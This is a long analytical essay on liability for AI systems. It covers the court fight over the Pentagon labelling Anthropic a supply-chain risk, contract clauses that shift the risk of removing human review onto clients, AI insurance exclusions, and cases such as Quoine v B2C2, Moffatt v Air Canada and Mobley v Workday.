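The case depended heavily on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone will manipulate a product to disrupt how it works. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant sabotage and malicious code. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority replied that this law refers to "any person", not an adversary, and requires no bad motive, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to meet the definition. The judges accepted that Anthropic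 had "noble intentions", but held that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The majority also rejected the free speech claim. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

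| | Lin's ruling | D.C. Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain law |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why officials acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, and the two readings of the statutes are compatible. The findings about motive are harder to reconcile because the same officials issued both designations over the same dispute.

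The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises Henderson as arguing that Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The majority held that, so the summary has almost certainly left out the word "not".

Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon or whether the military should use fully autonomous weapons. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and said it was free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit did not order Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Its ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but doesn't bar other agencies from using it.

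On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The objection has some force, because every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon would still have to show that a refusal threatened national security, but courts usually defer to its judgment on such questions.

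The government opposed a rehearing on November 18, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not announced a decision by then. Congress may also change the law. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill would bar the government from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, though the language it described would amend the statute in Lin's case.

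### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised these concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract language OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

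This clause sounds close to Anthropic's restriction but is much weaker. It mostly repeats limits the Pentagon has already set for itself in Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a person to approve each attack. If the Pentagon relaxed the directive, a limit that depends on department policy could relax with it, whereas Anthropic's would stay the same.

OpenAI also relied on technical safeguards. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". He was describing a competitor, and he later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. Unlike Anthropic's contract, technical safeguards can stop a prohibited use that the supplier would never have heard about. But they can also mistakenly block a permitted request in the middle of an operation, so the Pentagon's fear of unexpected refusals applies to OpenAI's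 models too, if their safeguards work as described.

Other suppliers have less room to bargain than they did in 2025. Hegseth's January order requires companies that want to sell AI services to the department to accept "any lawful use", and they have seen what happened to the one that refused. Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, warned the D.C. Circuit that the designation could discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon would reply that developers can adopt any safeguards that the military knows about and agrees to.

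### Why a payment clause would not have helped

Anthropic could have offered Claude for autonomous weapons at the Pentagon's risk. Many suppliers sell software on terms that make the client pay when it fails, and the Pentagon might have promised to cover any claim against the company. Anthropic did not propose this, and given its objection, such a promise would not have been enough.

If a drone running on Claude mistook a bus for a troop carrier and killed 30 passengers, the clause would protect Anthropic from financial loss by making the other organisation pay. It would not make the mistake any less likely, so it does not address Amodei's objection that the product would put troops and civilians in danger.

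The passengers on the bus also had no part in the contract, unlike a business that automates its own stock orders and so chooses to bear the losses. The passengers' families may never receive anything, because US law bars most claims against the government over combat in wartime. A promise to pay claims costs the Pentagon very little if nobody can bring a successful claim.

Terms that make a supplier pay for harm can sometimes prevent it by giving the supplier a reason to improve its product, as liability does for the maker of IDx-DR. A clause that made the Pentagon, rather than Anthropic, pay for wrongful deaths would remove one of Anthropic's reasons for caution. It would give the Pentagon a reason to test more carefully only if the payments were large enough to affect how it fights.

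Anthropic's refusal to supply the model keeps Claude from making that mistake, but it doesn't stop the Pentagon from building the weapon. If another company supplies the model instead, whether more or fewer civilians die depends on whether it makes more or fewer errors than Claude would have. The refusal most clearly saves lives if the Pentagon waits until someone has shown that a system is reliable enough, and after September's ruling the Pentagon decides whether to wait.

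## Contract clauses that put the risk of full automation on the client

Anthropic would not supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons on any terms. But most AI suppliers sell to ordinary businesses that may one day remove human review, and they use the contract to settle who pays if the system then makes a mistake. *4 Areas AI providers should concentrate on for customer contract success* (2022), a guide for AI startups by the law firm Withers, says that clients who fully automate an AI system should do so "at their own peril", and that the supplier shouldn't be liable if its client takes unnecessary risks.

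Withers was advising startups that sell to large companies under the law of England and Wales. Most of these customers ask the supplier to accept liability, and the firm recommended wording to exclude it in each of the three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the client's staff can reject any recommendation, so Withers thought the supplier couldn't reasonably be held liable for a bad one. With a human on the loop, the system makes routine decisions and refers others to a person, and Withers thought the supplier shouldn't be liable if that person does the job badly. With a human out of the loop, the firm's view was that the client has chosen to run the risk.

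The supplier therefore pays in none of these cases, as one would expect from advice written for suppliers, but this weakens the warning about full automation. A special rule for clients that remove the reviewer makes a difference only if the supplier accepts some liability while a person is reviewing. The advice does not say who pays when the system makes a bad routine decision even though its supervisor has done everything properly.

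In September 2026, *AI Deliverables and Liability*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, proposed that a supplier that uses AI to produce work for a client should be responsible for meeting the contract's requirements. Under the proposal, the client would bear losses caused by its own data or changes, or by its failure to carry out an agreed safeguard such as human review. The firm says no single approach has become standard in the market.

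### Building the clause

Suppose a travel company uses an AI agent to rebook customers whose flights have been cancelled, and an employee approves each new booking. When a storm closes an airport, a manager turns off the approval step to clear the backlog, and the agent books some customers tickets to the wrong city. The wording below is an invented example of how a contract might deal with this.

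| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Approved use | The Client may use the System to rebook customers whose flights an airline has cancelled. It may not use the System for anything else until both parties have tested that use and recorded its error rate. |
| Reviewer | A trained employee with the time and authority to change a booking must approve it before it takes effect. |
| Trigger | Full Automation starts when the Client lets bookings take effect without that approval, and ends when the Client restores it. |
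| Exclusion | The Supplier is not liable to the Client for losses from bookings made during Full Automation. |
| Indemnity | If anyone else claims against the Supplier for those losses, the Client will pay the Supplier's damages and reasonable legal costs. |
| Cap | For all other losses, the Supplier will pay the Client no more than one year's fees in any year. |
| Records | The System will record who turned approval on or off, when, and which version was running. Both parties may read the record and neither may change it. |
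| Exceptions | The exclusion and indemnity do not apply to the extent that the Supplier caused the loss by breaking this agreement, exceeding the agreed error rate or changing the System without notice. |

The supplier needs both the exclusion and the indemnity because they deal with different claimants. The exclusion stops the travel company from suing the supplier, but it doesn't bind a stranded passenger, who never signed the contract and may sue the supplier directly. If the passenger does sue, the indemnity requires the travel company to reimburse the supplier.

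If the trigger covered only a manager switching approval off, a company could avoid it by leaving approval on and having an employee click through a booking every second. The example therefore requires the reviewer to have time as well as authority. The supplier would still need the records to prove that the employee lacked time.

Records also protect the client. An update from the supplier might reset the approval setting, and without a log the travel company would struggle to show that its own manager had not changed it. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) recommends that companies secure rights to agents' logs, records of the tools they used, their instructions and the model version, and that these rights continue for a reasonable time after the contract ends. Its advice is for companies that hire a consultant to build agents into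 their systems, but a company that buys a finished agent needs the same evidence.

The exclusion can also put too much on the client. If the agent made 9,000 bookings during the storm and got 1% wrong, 90 customers would have bad tickets. Suppose reviewers normally catch 60% of errors. They would have caught 54 and missed 36, but the exclusion makes the travel company bear the losses from all 90. Since nobody can tell which 36 the reviewers would have missed, the parties could agree in advance that the exclusion covers 60% of the losses and that their usual rules apply to the rest. Suppliers would probably resist, since they would have to discuss how many errors get past a reviewer.

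### Whether the client keeps its reviewers

The clause also affects whether the client removes human review. Suppose the travel company rebooks 100,000 customers a year. The agent gets 1% of the bookings wrong, and each error costs £800. Review costs £3 a booking and catches 60% of the errors.

without review: 1,000 × £800 = £800,000

with review: (100,000 × £3) + (400 × £800) = £620,000

Review saves £180,000 a year overall, but the company's own costs depend on who pays for the errors.

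| Who pays for the errors | Company's cost without review | Company's cost with review | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays for all of them | £800,000 | £620,000 | Review |
| The supplier pays for all of them | £0 | £300,000 | Full automation |
| The company pays, but customers recover only a quarter of their losses | £200,000 | £380,000 | Full automation |

The best argument for the clause is that the company decides whether to review, so it should bear the cost of a bad decision. If the supplier pays for every error, the company saves £300,000 by dismissing its reviewers, while the supplier's bill rises from £320,000 to £800,000.

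The argument assumes that the people harmed get their money back. Some customers won't realise that the company owes them anything, and others will decide that £800 isn't worth a dispute. In the nH Predict lawsuit, the patients say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal a refusal. If customers recover a quarter of their losses, the company saves £180,000 by dropping review, and its customers lose another £360,000 that they never recover. The clause can't prevent this, because it only divides claimed losses between two businesses.

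Review of one booking prevents, on average,

0.01 × 0.6 × £800 = £4.80

of losses and costs £3. The company therefore has a financial reason to keep reviewing only if customers recover more than 3/4.80, or 62.5%, of what they lose. A company that pays customers promptly without waiting for them to complain would meet that threshold, but it would probably have been careful without the clause.

The result also depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they came to trust the agent and caught only 30% of its errors, review would prevent £2.40 of losses per booking, less than its £3 cost, even for a company that bore all the losses. The example leaves out the correct bookings that reviewers spoil and the seats that sell out while a customer waits for approval.

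A supplier could achieve the same result without an exclusion by charging more for unreviewed use. It could accept liability for the errors and, whenever the client turned review off, add £480,000 a year to its fee to cover the extra cost of those errors. The client would save £300,000 on reviewers but pay £480,000 more in fees, so it would keep the reviewers. The supplier would also still have a reason to make the agent more accurate. To set this fee, it would need to know the error rate with and without review. Mayer Brown writes that neither party to an agent contract can model the risk well, which helps explain why suppliers prefer to exclude liability.

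### What a client can ask for in return

A client that doesn't negotiate may already carry most of the risk. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual terms for agents, under which the supplier provides the software "as is", disclaims responsibility for its accuracy, and caps its total liability at the fees. The supplier also excludes liability for lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, which are the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause. On these terms, the travel company would gain little from a supplier's promise to pay while review was on.

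In July 2026 the Intellectual Property Owners Association, an American trade body, published *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, a detailed set of counter-terms for companies that buy AI. Most of the nine authors work for businesses such as Caterpillar and Capital One, but their draft still accepts the main duty in the supplier's clause. A customer that uses AI for legal, medical, safety-critical or regulatory decisions must "implement robust human review" and check the outputs independently, in proportion to the risk. The draft also makes the customer responsible for how it uses the outputs and requires it to indemnify the supplier against claims from people downstream of the customer.

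The buyer's protection is an exception to these terms. The supplier remains liable to the extent that a loss arises from its own breach of the agreement. This is worth little if the supplier hasn't promised anything it could breach, so Bridge and colleagues add several promises:

- The outputs will be materially accurate and meet the accuracy targets in an attached schedule.
- The supplier will not make changes that materially reduce accuracy. If a proposed change might do so, the customer can refuse it or end the affected part of the contract without a penalty.
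- The customer can stay on one version of the model for at least 12 months after its release, and the supplier must give 90 days' notice before it then withdraws that version. (Both periods are starting points for negotiation.)
- The supplier will promptly report any material change to the model, including a change to another company's model underneath it.

Staying on one model version matters most to a client that has tested its system properly. If the travel company measured a 1% error rate in March and the supplier replaced the model in April, the company would be running an untested system without having decided to.

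An accuracy promise also needs a method of measurement. Suppliers object that AI is probabilistic, so they can't guarantee any single answer. Bridge and colleagues suggest that customers accept this and ask for a statistical commitment on specified tasks. If the travel company checked 2,000 random bookings and the true error rate was 1%, it would expect about 20 errors and would find 30 or more only about 2% of the time. The contract could therefore treat 30 or more errors as evidence of a breach. The toolkit's yearly right to audit the supplier covers security, so a client that cares about accuracy has to settle the testing method separately.

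A low liability cap can leave the client with most of the loss when a supplier breaks its promise. Suppose the supplier promised an error rate of 1% and the real rate was 3%. The agent would make 2,000 more errors than agreed, at a cost of £1.6 million. If the supplier's liability were capped at one year's fees of £100,000, the client would recover about 6% of that cost. The supplier would reach the cap after 125 of these errors, and preventing any beyond that number would save it nothing under the contract. Morgan Lewis therefore suggests separate or higher caps for specific risks. In Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’*, written for financial firms, Yvonne Dunn expects suppliers to propose standard terms for most losses and different terms, such as a higher cap, for losses related to AI.

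Bridge and colleagues also cover usage policies, which suppliers often incorporate into their contracts. A supplier that builds on Claude must pass on Anthropic's rules about qualified reviewers, and Anthropic gave businesses about five weeks' notice of the latest version. If the contract lets the supplier change its policy freely, a client could end up in breach, and liable under its indemnity, for an arrangement that was allowed when it signed. The toolkit advises customers to see the policy in writing before they sign, and to insist that material changes either require their consent or give them a right to leave.

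Few small clients will get all these terms. The toolkit includes fallback wording for customers facing a stronger supplier, and some of it makes the customer solely responsible unless the supplier commits fraud or gross negligence. Clifford Chance says that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may be unable to negotiate at all, and recommends limiting what the agent can do. For instance, the travel company could require approval before the agent books any ticket over £400, which would reduce its losses whatever the contract said.

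### Whether the party that chooses should pay

The argument for the clause is that whoever chooses full automation should pay for its consequences. The travel company knows what a missed flight would do to its customers, keeps the money it saves on reviewers, and can bring the reviewers back at any time. A supplier that had to pay for every client's errors would raise its fees for all of them, so careful clients would subsidise careless ones. Morgan Lewis warns that such a supplier would in effect insure decisions it can't control.

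This is persuasive when the client has a real choice and knows enough to make it, but less so when the supplier markets the product as autonomous. Suppose the supplier claims in its sales brochure that the travel company will no longer need a rebooking team, and the company buys the agent to save the £300,000 it spends on review. If the contract requires a reviewer for every booking, the company must either give up the saving or accept a risk that the supplier didn't mention in the brochure. The company did choose full automation, but on the supplier's recommendation. Michigan's agency likewise chose to automate its fraud findings, but a supplier had helped write the specification. A supplier that wants to exclude liability for unreviewed use should at least describe the approved use the same way in its advertising and its contract.

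The argument also weakens when only the supplier knows the error rate. Suppose the travel company believes that the agent gets 0.5% of bookings wrong. It would calculate:

expected cost without review: 500 × £800 = £400,000

expected cost with review: £300,000 + (200 × £800) = £460,000

The company would sensibly drop review, but it would lose £180,000 a year by doing so if the true rate was 1%. It would control the decision but lack the information to make it well. If the supplier were liable, as the maker of IDx-DR has agreed to be, the supplier would have a reason to disclose the rate or lower it.

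With some products, the client can't review decisions. Mayer Brown gives the example of software that detects and responds to attacks on a company's computers, which has to act before a person could review the response. If the contract required the client to have someone approve each response, the client would breach it by using the software as intended. The supplier made the important decision when it designed a product that has to act by itself. The client can still limit what the software may do, for example by letting it disconnect laptops but not the servers that a hospital's wards depend on. It would be fair for the client to be responsible for those settings and the supplier for how the software behaves within them.

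Mayer Brown recommends matching responsibility to control but admits that this is hard to apply because control is often divided. An agent's behaviour may depend on the client's data, the consultant's configuration and another company's model. The companies that make the most advanced models often disclaim liability for accuracy, and Luke Scanlon of Pinsent Masons warns that suppliers may pass these limits on to their customers. If each business in the chain does so, the risk may end up with the one that has the least control over the model.

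The supplier's strongest argument is that one fault can affect all its clients at once. If a bad update caused £800,000 of losses at each of 50 travel companies, the total would be £40 million, which could bankrupt a startup and leave most of the clients unpaid. This is a good reason to cap liability but a weaker reason to exclude it altogether, because only the supplier could have tested the update before all 50 clients received it.

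### Quoine v B2C2

Businesses that let their programs act unattended can't rely on a court to undo the result. The leading example is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case about 13 cryptocurrency trades that no person had approved.

Quoine ran an exchange and, by its own estimate, placed about 98% of the market-making orders there, the standing offers that let other users buy or sell at any time. On April 13, 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these orders. The program stopped making new offers for trades between ether and bitcoin, and the existing ones gradually ran out. On April 19, the exchange's software flagged two traders as possibly unable to repay the ether they had borrowed, and bought ether for them at the best price available.

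The best price available soon came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software could keep running when it had too few offers to work from. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2's program sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for more than 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades.

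The court held, by four to one, that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". In a separate notice on its website, Quoine warned that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the trial judge found that the notice was not part of the contract, and the appeal judges agreed that nothing in the documents allowed the cancellation. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that the majority included the chief justice of Singapore and a former chief justice of Australia.

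Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the two buyers had made an obvious mistake about the price. Nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the programs made the trades. He had not expected anyone to pay the fallback price and had not set out to exploit an error. The court refused to consider what the parties would have agreed face to face, because they had chosen "not to bargain for a right to review, confirm or invalidate" the programs' trades.

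The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have given the traders more protection. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he thought a court could set such a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. Under this approach, a business that removes human review can still rely on what a human would have noticed.

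The majority's reasoning helps a supplier that wants to enforce a clause about unattended use against a business client. But the case was about whether trades stood, not about who pays for a faulty AI system. The programs were also deterministic, meaning they always gave the same output for the same input. A programmer's intentions are a much poorer guide to how a trained model behaves, because the programmer did not write its responses.

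Quoine, which ran the exchange, lost the case even though its terms stated that customers used it at their own risk and that Quoine was not responsible for their losses. Those general disclaimers did not allow Quoine to break its specific promise that trades were final. Similarly, an AI supplier with a general disclaimer could still be bound by a specific promise about accuracy.

If a travel company's AI agent buys a £9,000 ticket by mistake, an exclusion or indemnity in the AI supplier's contract determines only whether the company or the supplier bears the cost. The company can cancel the ticket only if the airline's terms give it the right to do so.

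### What an indemnity is worth

An indemnity is worth only what the party giving it can pay. Suppose a travel company has promised to cover passengers' claims against its AI supplier but has only £600,000. If passengers win £2 million from the supplier, the supplier bears at least £1.4 million and the travel company goes out of business. The travel company's insurance could cover more of the loss, but insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

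In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Depending on the form, they remove cover for some or all of bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury". Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition of generative AI, which covers a learning system trained on data that can "create content or responses". That would include a rebooking agent built on a language model but not Michigan's if-then rules, which were not trained on data. Lawyers could argue about whether it includes a system that looks at a scan and answers "refer".

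Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use these forms. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them, but one of the people who wrote the exclusions couldn't say how many insurers had adopted them. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told the publication that some insurers might cover AI for a higher premium instead, because clients may not want a policy that excludes something they use every day.

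For a bad professional decision, a business would usually look to its professional liability policy, also called errors and omissions cover, rather than its general liability insurance. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for this and two other kinds of policy. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", as quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Under such a policy, an employee's approval of the booking wouldn't help the travel company. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that exclusions will spread through these kinds of insurance.

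If an insurance policy doesn't mention AI, whether it pays may depend on whether a person reviewed the AI's output. National Law Review gives the example of an AI note-taker that invents a detail about a patient, who then dies after a misdiagnosis. If a doctor read the note and missed the error, this is an ordinary malpractice claim, and the hospital's professional liability insurance should cover it. If the note was used for a prescription without a doctor seeing it, the insurer could question whether anyone had provided a professional service. A client that removes its reviewer could therefore trigger its indemnity to the supplier and put at risk the insurance it was relying on to pay.

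Cyber insurance is unlikely to fill the gap. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) found in December that AI exclusions weren't yet common in cyber policies, so a business attacked by an AI agent may well have cover. But the cyber policy of the business running the agent may not cover harm to others. Its errors and omissions policy will generally require a wrongful act by the business itself, which may be hard to identify when the agent acted alone.

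*AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, suggests that much of the present insurance cover for AI is accidental. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risks that insurers now cover fall under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. The Insurance Services Office is considering a further exclusion for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if they impose AI exclusions. Specialist cover exists, including a Munich Re policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. That would be ample for the travel company but is small compared with the liabilities of the largest AI developers.

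To help ensure that the client can pay on its indemnity, a supplier can require it to hold insurance that expressly covers unreviewed AI decisions, and to report any new exclusion when the policy renews. The contract could suspend the client's right to turn off review if that cover ends. The client also has to describe its use of AI accurately to its insurer. National Law Review warns that an inaccurate account could give the insurer grounds to cancel the policy after a serious claim. A travel company would take that risk if it said its staff approve every booking when managers regularly turn approval off.

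The supplier may be better insured against losses caused by AI than its client. National Law Review presumes that an errors and omissions policy sold to an AI company doesn't exclude such losses, since AI is the company's business. If so, a clause that moves the risk of full automation to the client can move it from a business whose insurer would pay to one whose insurer might not. If the client is a travel company, for example, a stranded passenger could win a claim against it and still receive very little.

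## Where the law overrides such a clause

A supplier and a client can agree which of them pays when an unreviewed decision goes wrong, but the person harmed never signed that agreement and can sue either business. A court may also refuse to enforce an exclusion clause, and the client may have had no right to remove the human reviewer. Telling users to check the system's output may not protect either business from liability. How much these limits matter depends on the country and the kind of harm.

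### Claims by people who signed nothing

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused a partial refund.

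In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline carelessly gave inaccurate information to a customer it owed a duty of care, and that the customer reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

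The decision does not mention a supplier. If Air Canada had bought the chatbot under a contract that put all the risk on the supplier, it would still have had to pay Moffatt and then claim the money back from the supplier. The airline relied on its own terms with passengers but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a clear term could have protected it. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. It also rests on Air Canada's failure to take reasonable care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence.

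In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, and named no employer as a defendant. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and that all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour.

The US laws Mobley relied on prohibit discrimination by employers, and Workday was not his prospective employer. But the laws define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent. He alleged that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, whose software recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin dismissed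 his claims of intentional discrimination and rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency.

The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group much more than others, regardless of intent. If a tool passed 300 of 1,000 younger applicants but 200 of 1,000 older ones, the older applicants would be a third less likely to pass. The employer or supplier could still defend the practice, for example by showing that the job required it. Lin did not want companies to "escape liability for hiring decisions by saying that function has been handed over", according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

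One difficulty with the theory is that an agent normally acts under the control of the business it represents, and employers can't see how Workday's software scores people. Chang (*Algorithm as Agent*, 2026) replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can end the contract, turn off features, audit the results and override individual decisions. But clients have similar rights over most software, so this reply alone would make nearly every supplier an agent. Chang therefore distinguishes suppliers by how much their product contributes to the decision. A supplier that scores applicants would be an agent, but one that only provides a searchable database would not.

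Under this approach, removing human review could increase the supplier's legal risk. Workday can argue that the employer decided if a recruiter studies every application, but this argument is much weaker if the software rejects people by itself. A clause that puts the risk of full automation on the client would then apply in the cases where applicants had the best claim against the supplier.

The federal government has become less interested in such claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and that April the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang, who supports the agent theory, argues that it survives because it rests on the wording of the statutes and the ordinary law of agency. No appeals court has yet ruled on the theory in this case.

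### Where the Workday case stands

Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group in May 2025, and that more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let applicants who live and sought jobs outside California proceed with claims under California law. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, she did so because they alleged that Workday developed and ran the screening tools from its California headquarters. If that reasoning holds, a supplier may face claims under its home state's law over decisions its clients make in other states.

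Workday then failed to get an immediate appeal on the age claim (Mealey's (2026), in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*). In September the applicants asked to bring their other claims as a class action too, arguing that separate lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic (Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). They say Workday used the same screening logic for all its customers, so the court can decide once whether that logic produced unequal results.

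Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Lin to dissolve the existing age group. It argues that customers configure the software differently and make their own decisions, and that most never used one of the three features at issue. That argument could defeat the class action without showing that the tools are fair, and applicants could then bring individual claims. Lin will hold a hearing in March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Workday says in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that it tests them rigorously for harm to protected groups. As in the Michigan lawsuit against FAST and CSG, no court has found the supplier liable.

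If Workday had to pay, it might try to recover the money from its customers under an indemnity. American appeals courts have disagreed about whether a business can pass on liability for discrimination. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), the Fourth Circuit refused to let a building owner recover from its architect the cost of making apartments accessible to disabled people, because owners who could pass on the whole cost would have less reason to obey the law. In *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM Services* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let the city pursue a contractor that had promised to cover losses from its own faulty work. Neither case involved software. An employer that covered Workday's losses might be paying for a fault it could not see.

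### Exclusion clauses under English law

The Withers guide to putting the risk of full automation on the client was written for contracts under the law of England and Wales. There, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 limits what businesses can exclude. (Contracts with consumers have had their own rules, in the Consumer Rights Act, since 2015.)

A business can never exclude its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. It can exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence only if the clause is reasonable. The same test applies to losses from a breach of contract when the client has agreed to the supplier's written standard terms. The supplier has to prove that the clause was reasonable, given what both sides knew or should have known when they made the contract. If the clause caps liability at a fixed sum, the court also considers the supplier's resources and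 whether it could have insured itself.

*St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996) concerned software that a council used to set a local tax. An error in the software overstated the population by nearly 3,000, so the council set the tax too low. The supplier's contract capped its liability at £100,000. The Court of Appeal agreed that the cap was unreasonable. The supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance, and the council had little bargaining power.

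Five years later, in *Watford Electronics Ltd v Sanderson CFL Ltd*, the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's exclusion of indirect losses and its cap on liability at the price paid. The client was an experienced business that had negotiated some of the terms and used similar ones with its own customers. The court was reluctant to release a business from a bargain that the business had been able to assess for itself.

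Both cases are about ordinary faulty software, and English courts have not settled how the test applies to a clause triggered by removing a human reviewer. The travel company in the earlier example would have the weaker case if it had negotiated the clause, knew the agent's error rate, and could restore review at any time. It would have the stronger case if the supplier had advertised the agent as fully autonomous and withheld its error rate. The exclusion is also harder to justify if the supplier's insurance covers AI errors and the client can't buy such cover.

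An indemnity is harder to challenge than an exclusion. In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire) Ltd* (1987), a digger driver's negligence killed a man, and the Court of Appeal let the company that supplied the driver recover the compensation from the company that hired him. The ban on excluding liability for death did not prevent this, because the man's widow had been paid. The 1977 Act protects the victim's claim but leaves businesses considerable freedom to decide which of them pays it.

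The Act's main controls don't apply if English law governs the contract only because the parties chose it, so they may not bind a foreign supplier. A client in London that buys software from a company in California therefore can't assume that the reasonableness test applies just because the contract has an English-law clause.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

For some kinds of harm, EU law lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it in the course of a business.

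Only individuals can claim. They can seek compensation for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless they use it only for work;
- the loss or corruption of data that they don't use for work.

The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

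No contract can exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person. Suppose a hospital buys an AI-controlled insulin pump and agrees to bear all the risk if its nurses stop checking the doses. The nurses stop checking, and a software defect causes an overdose that injures a patient. The patient can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer despite the hospital's conduct, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some or all of the money from the hospital.

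The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and discrimination or a breach of privacy doesn't trigger liability by itself. That leaves out most of the decisions in earlier sections, such as refusing a benefit, a job or a loan. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law to help people prove fault when AI causes other kinds of harm, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Those claims depend on other EU laws and on each country's own rules.

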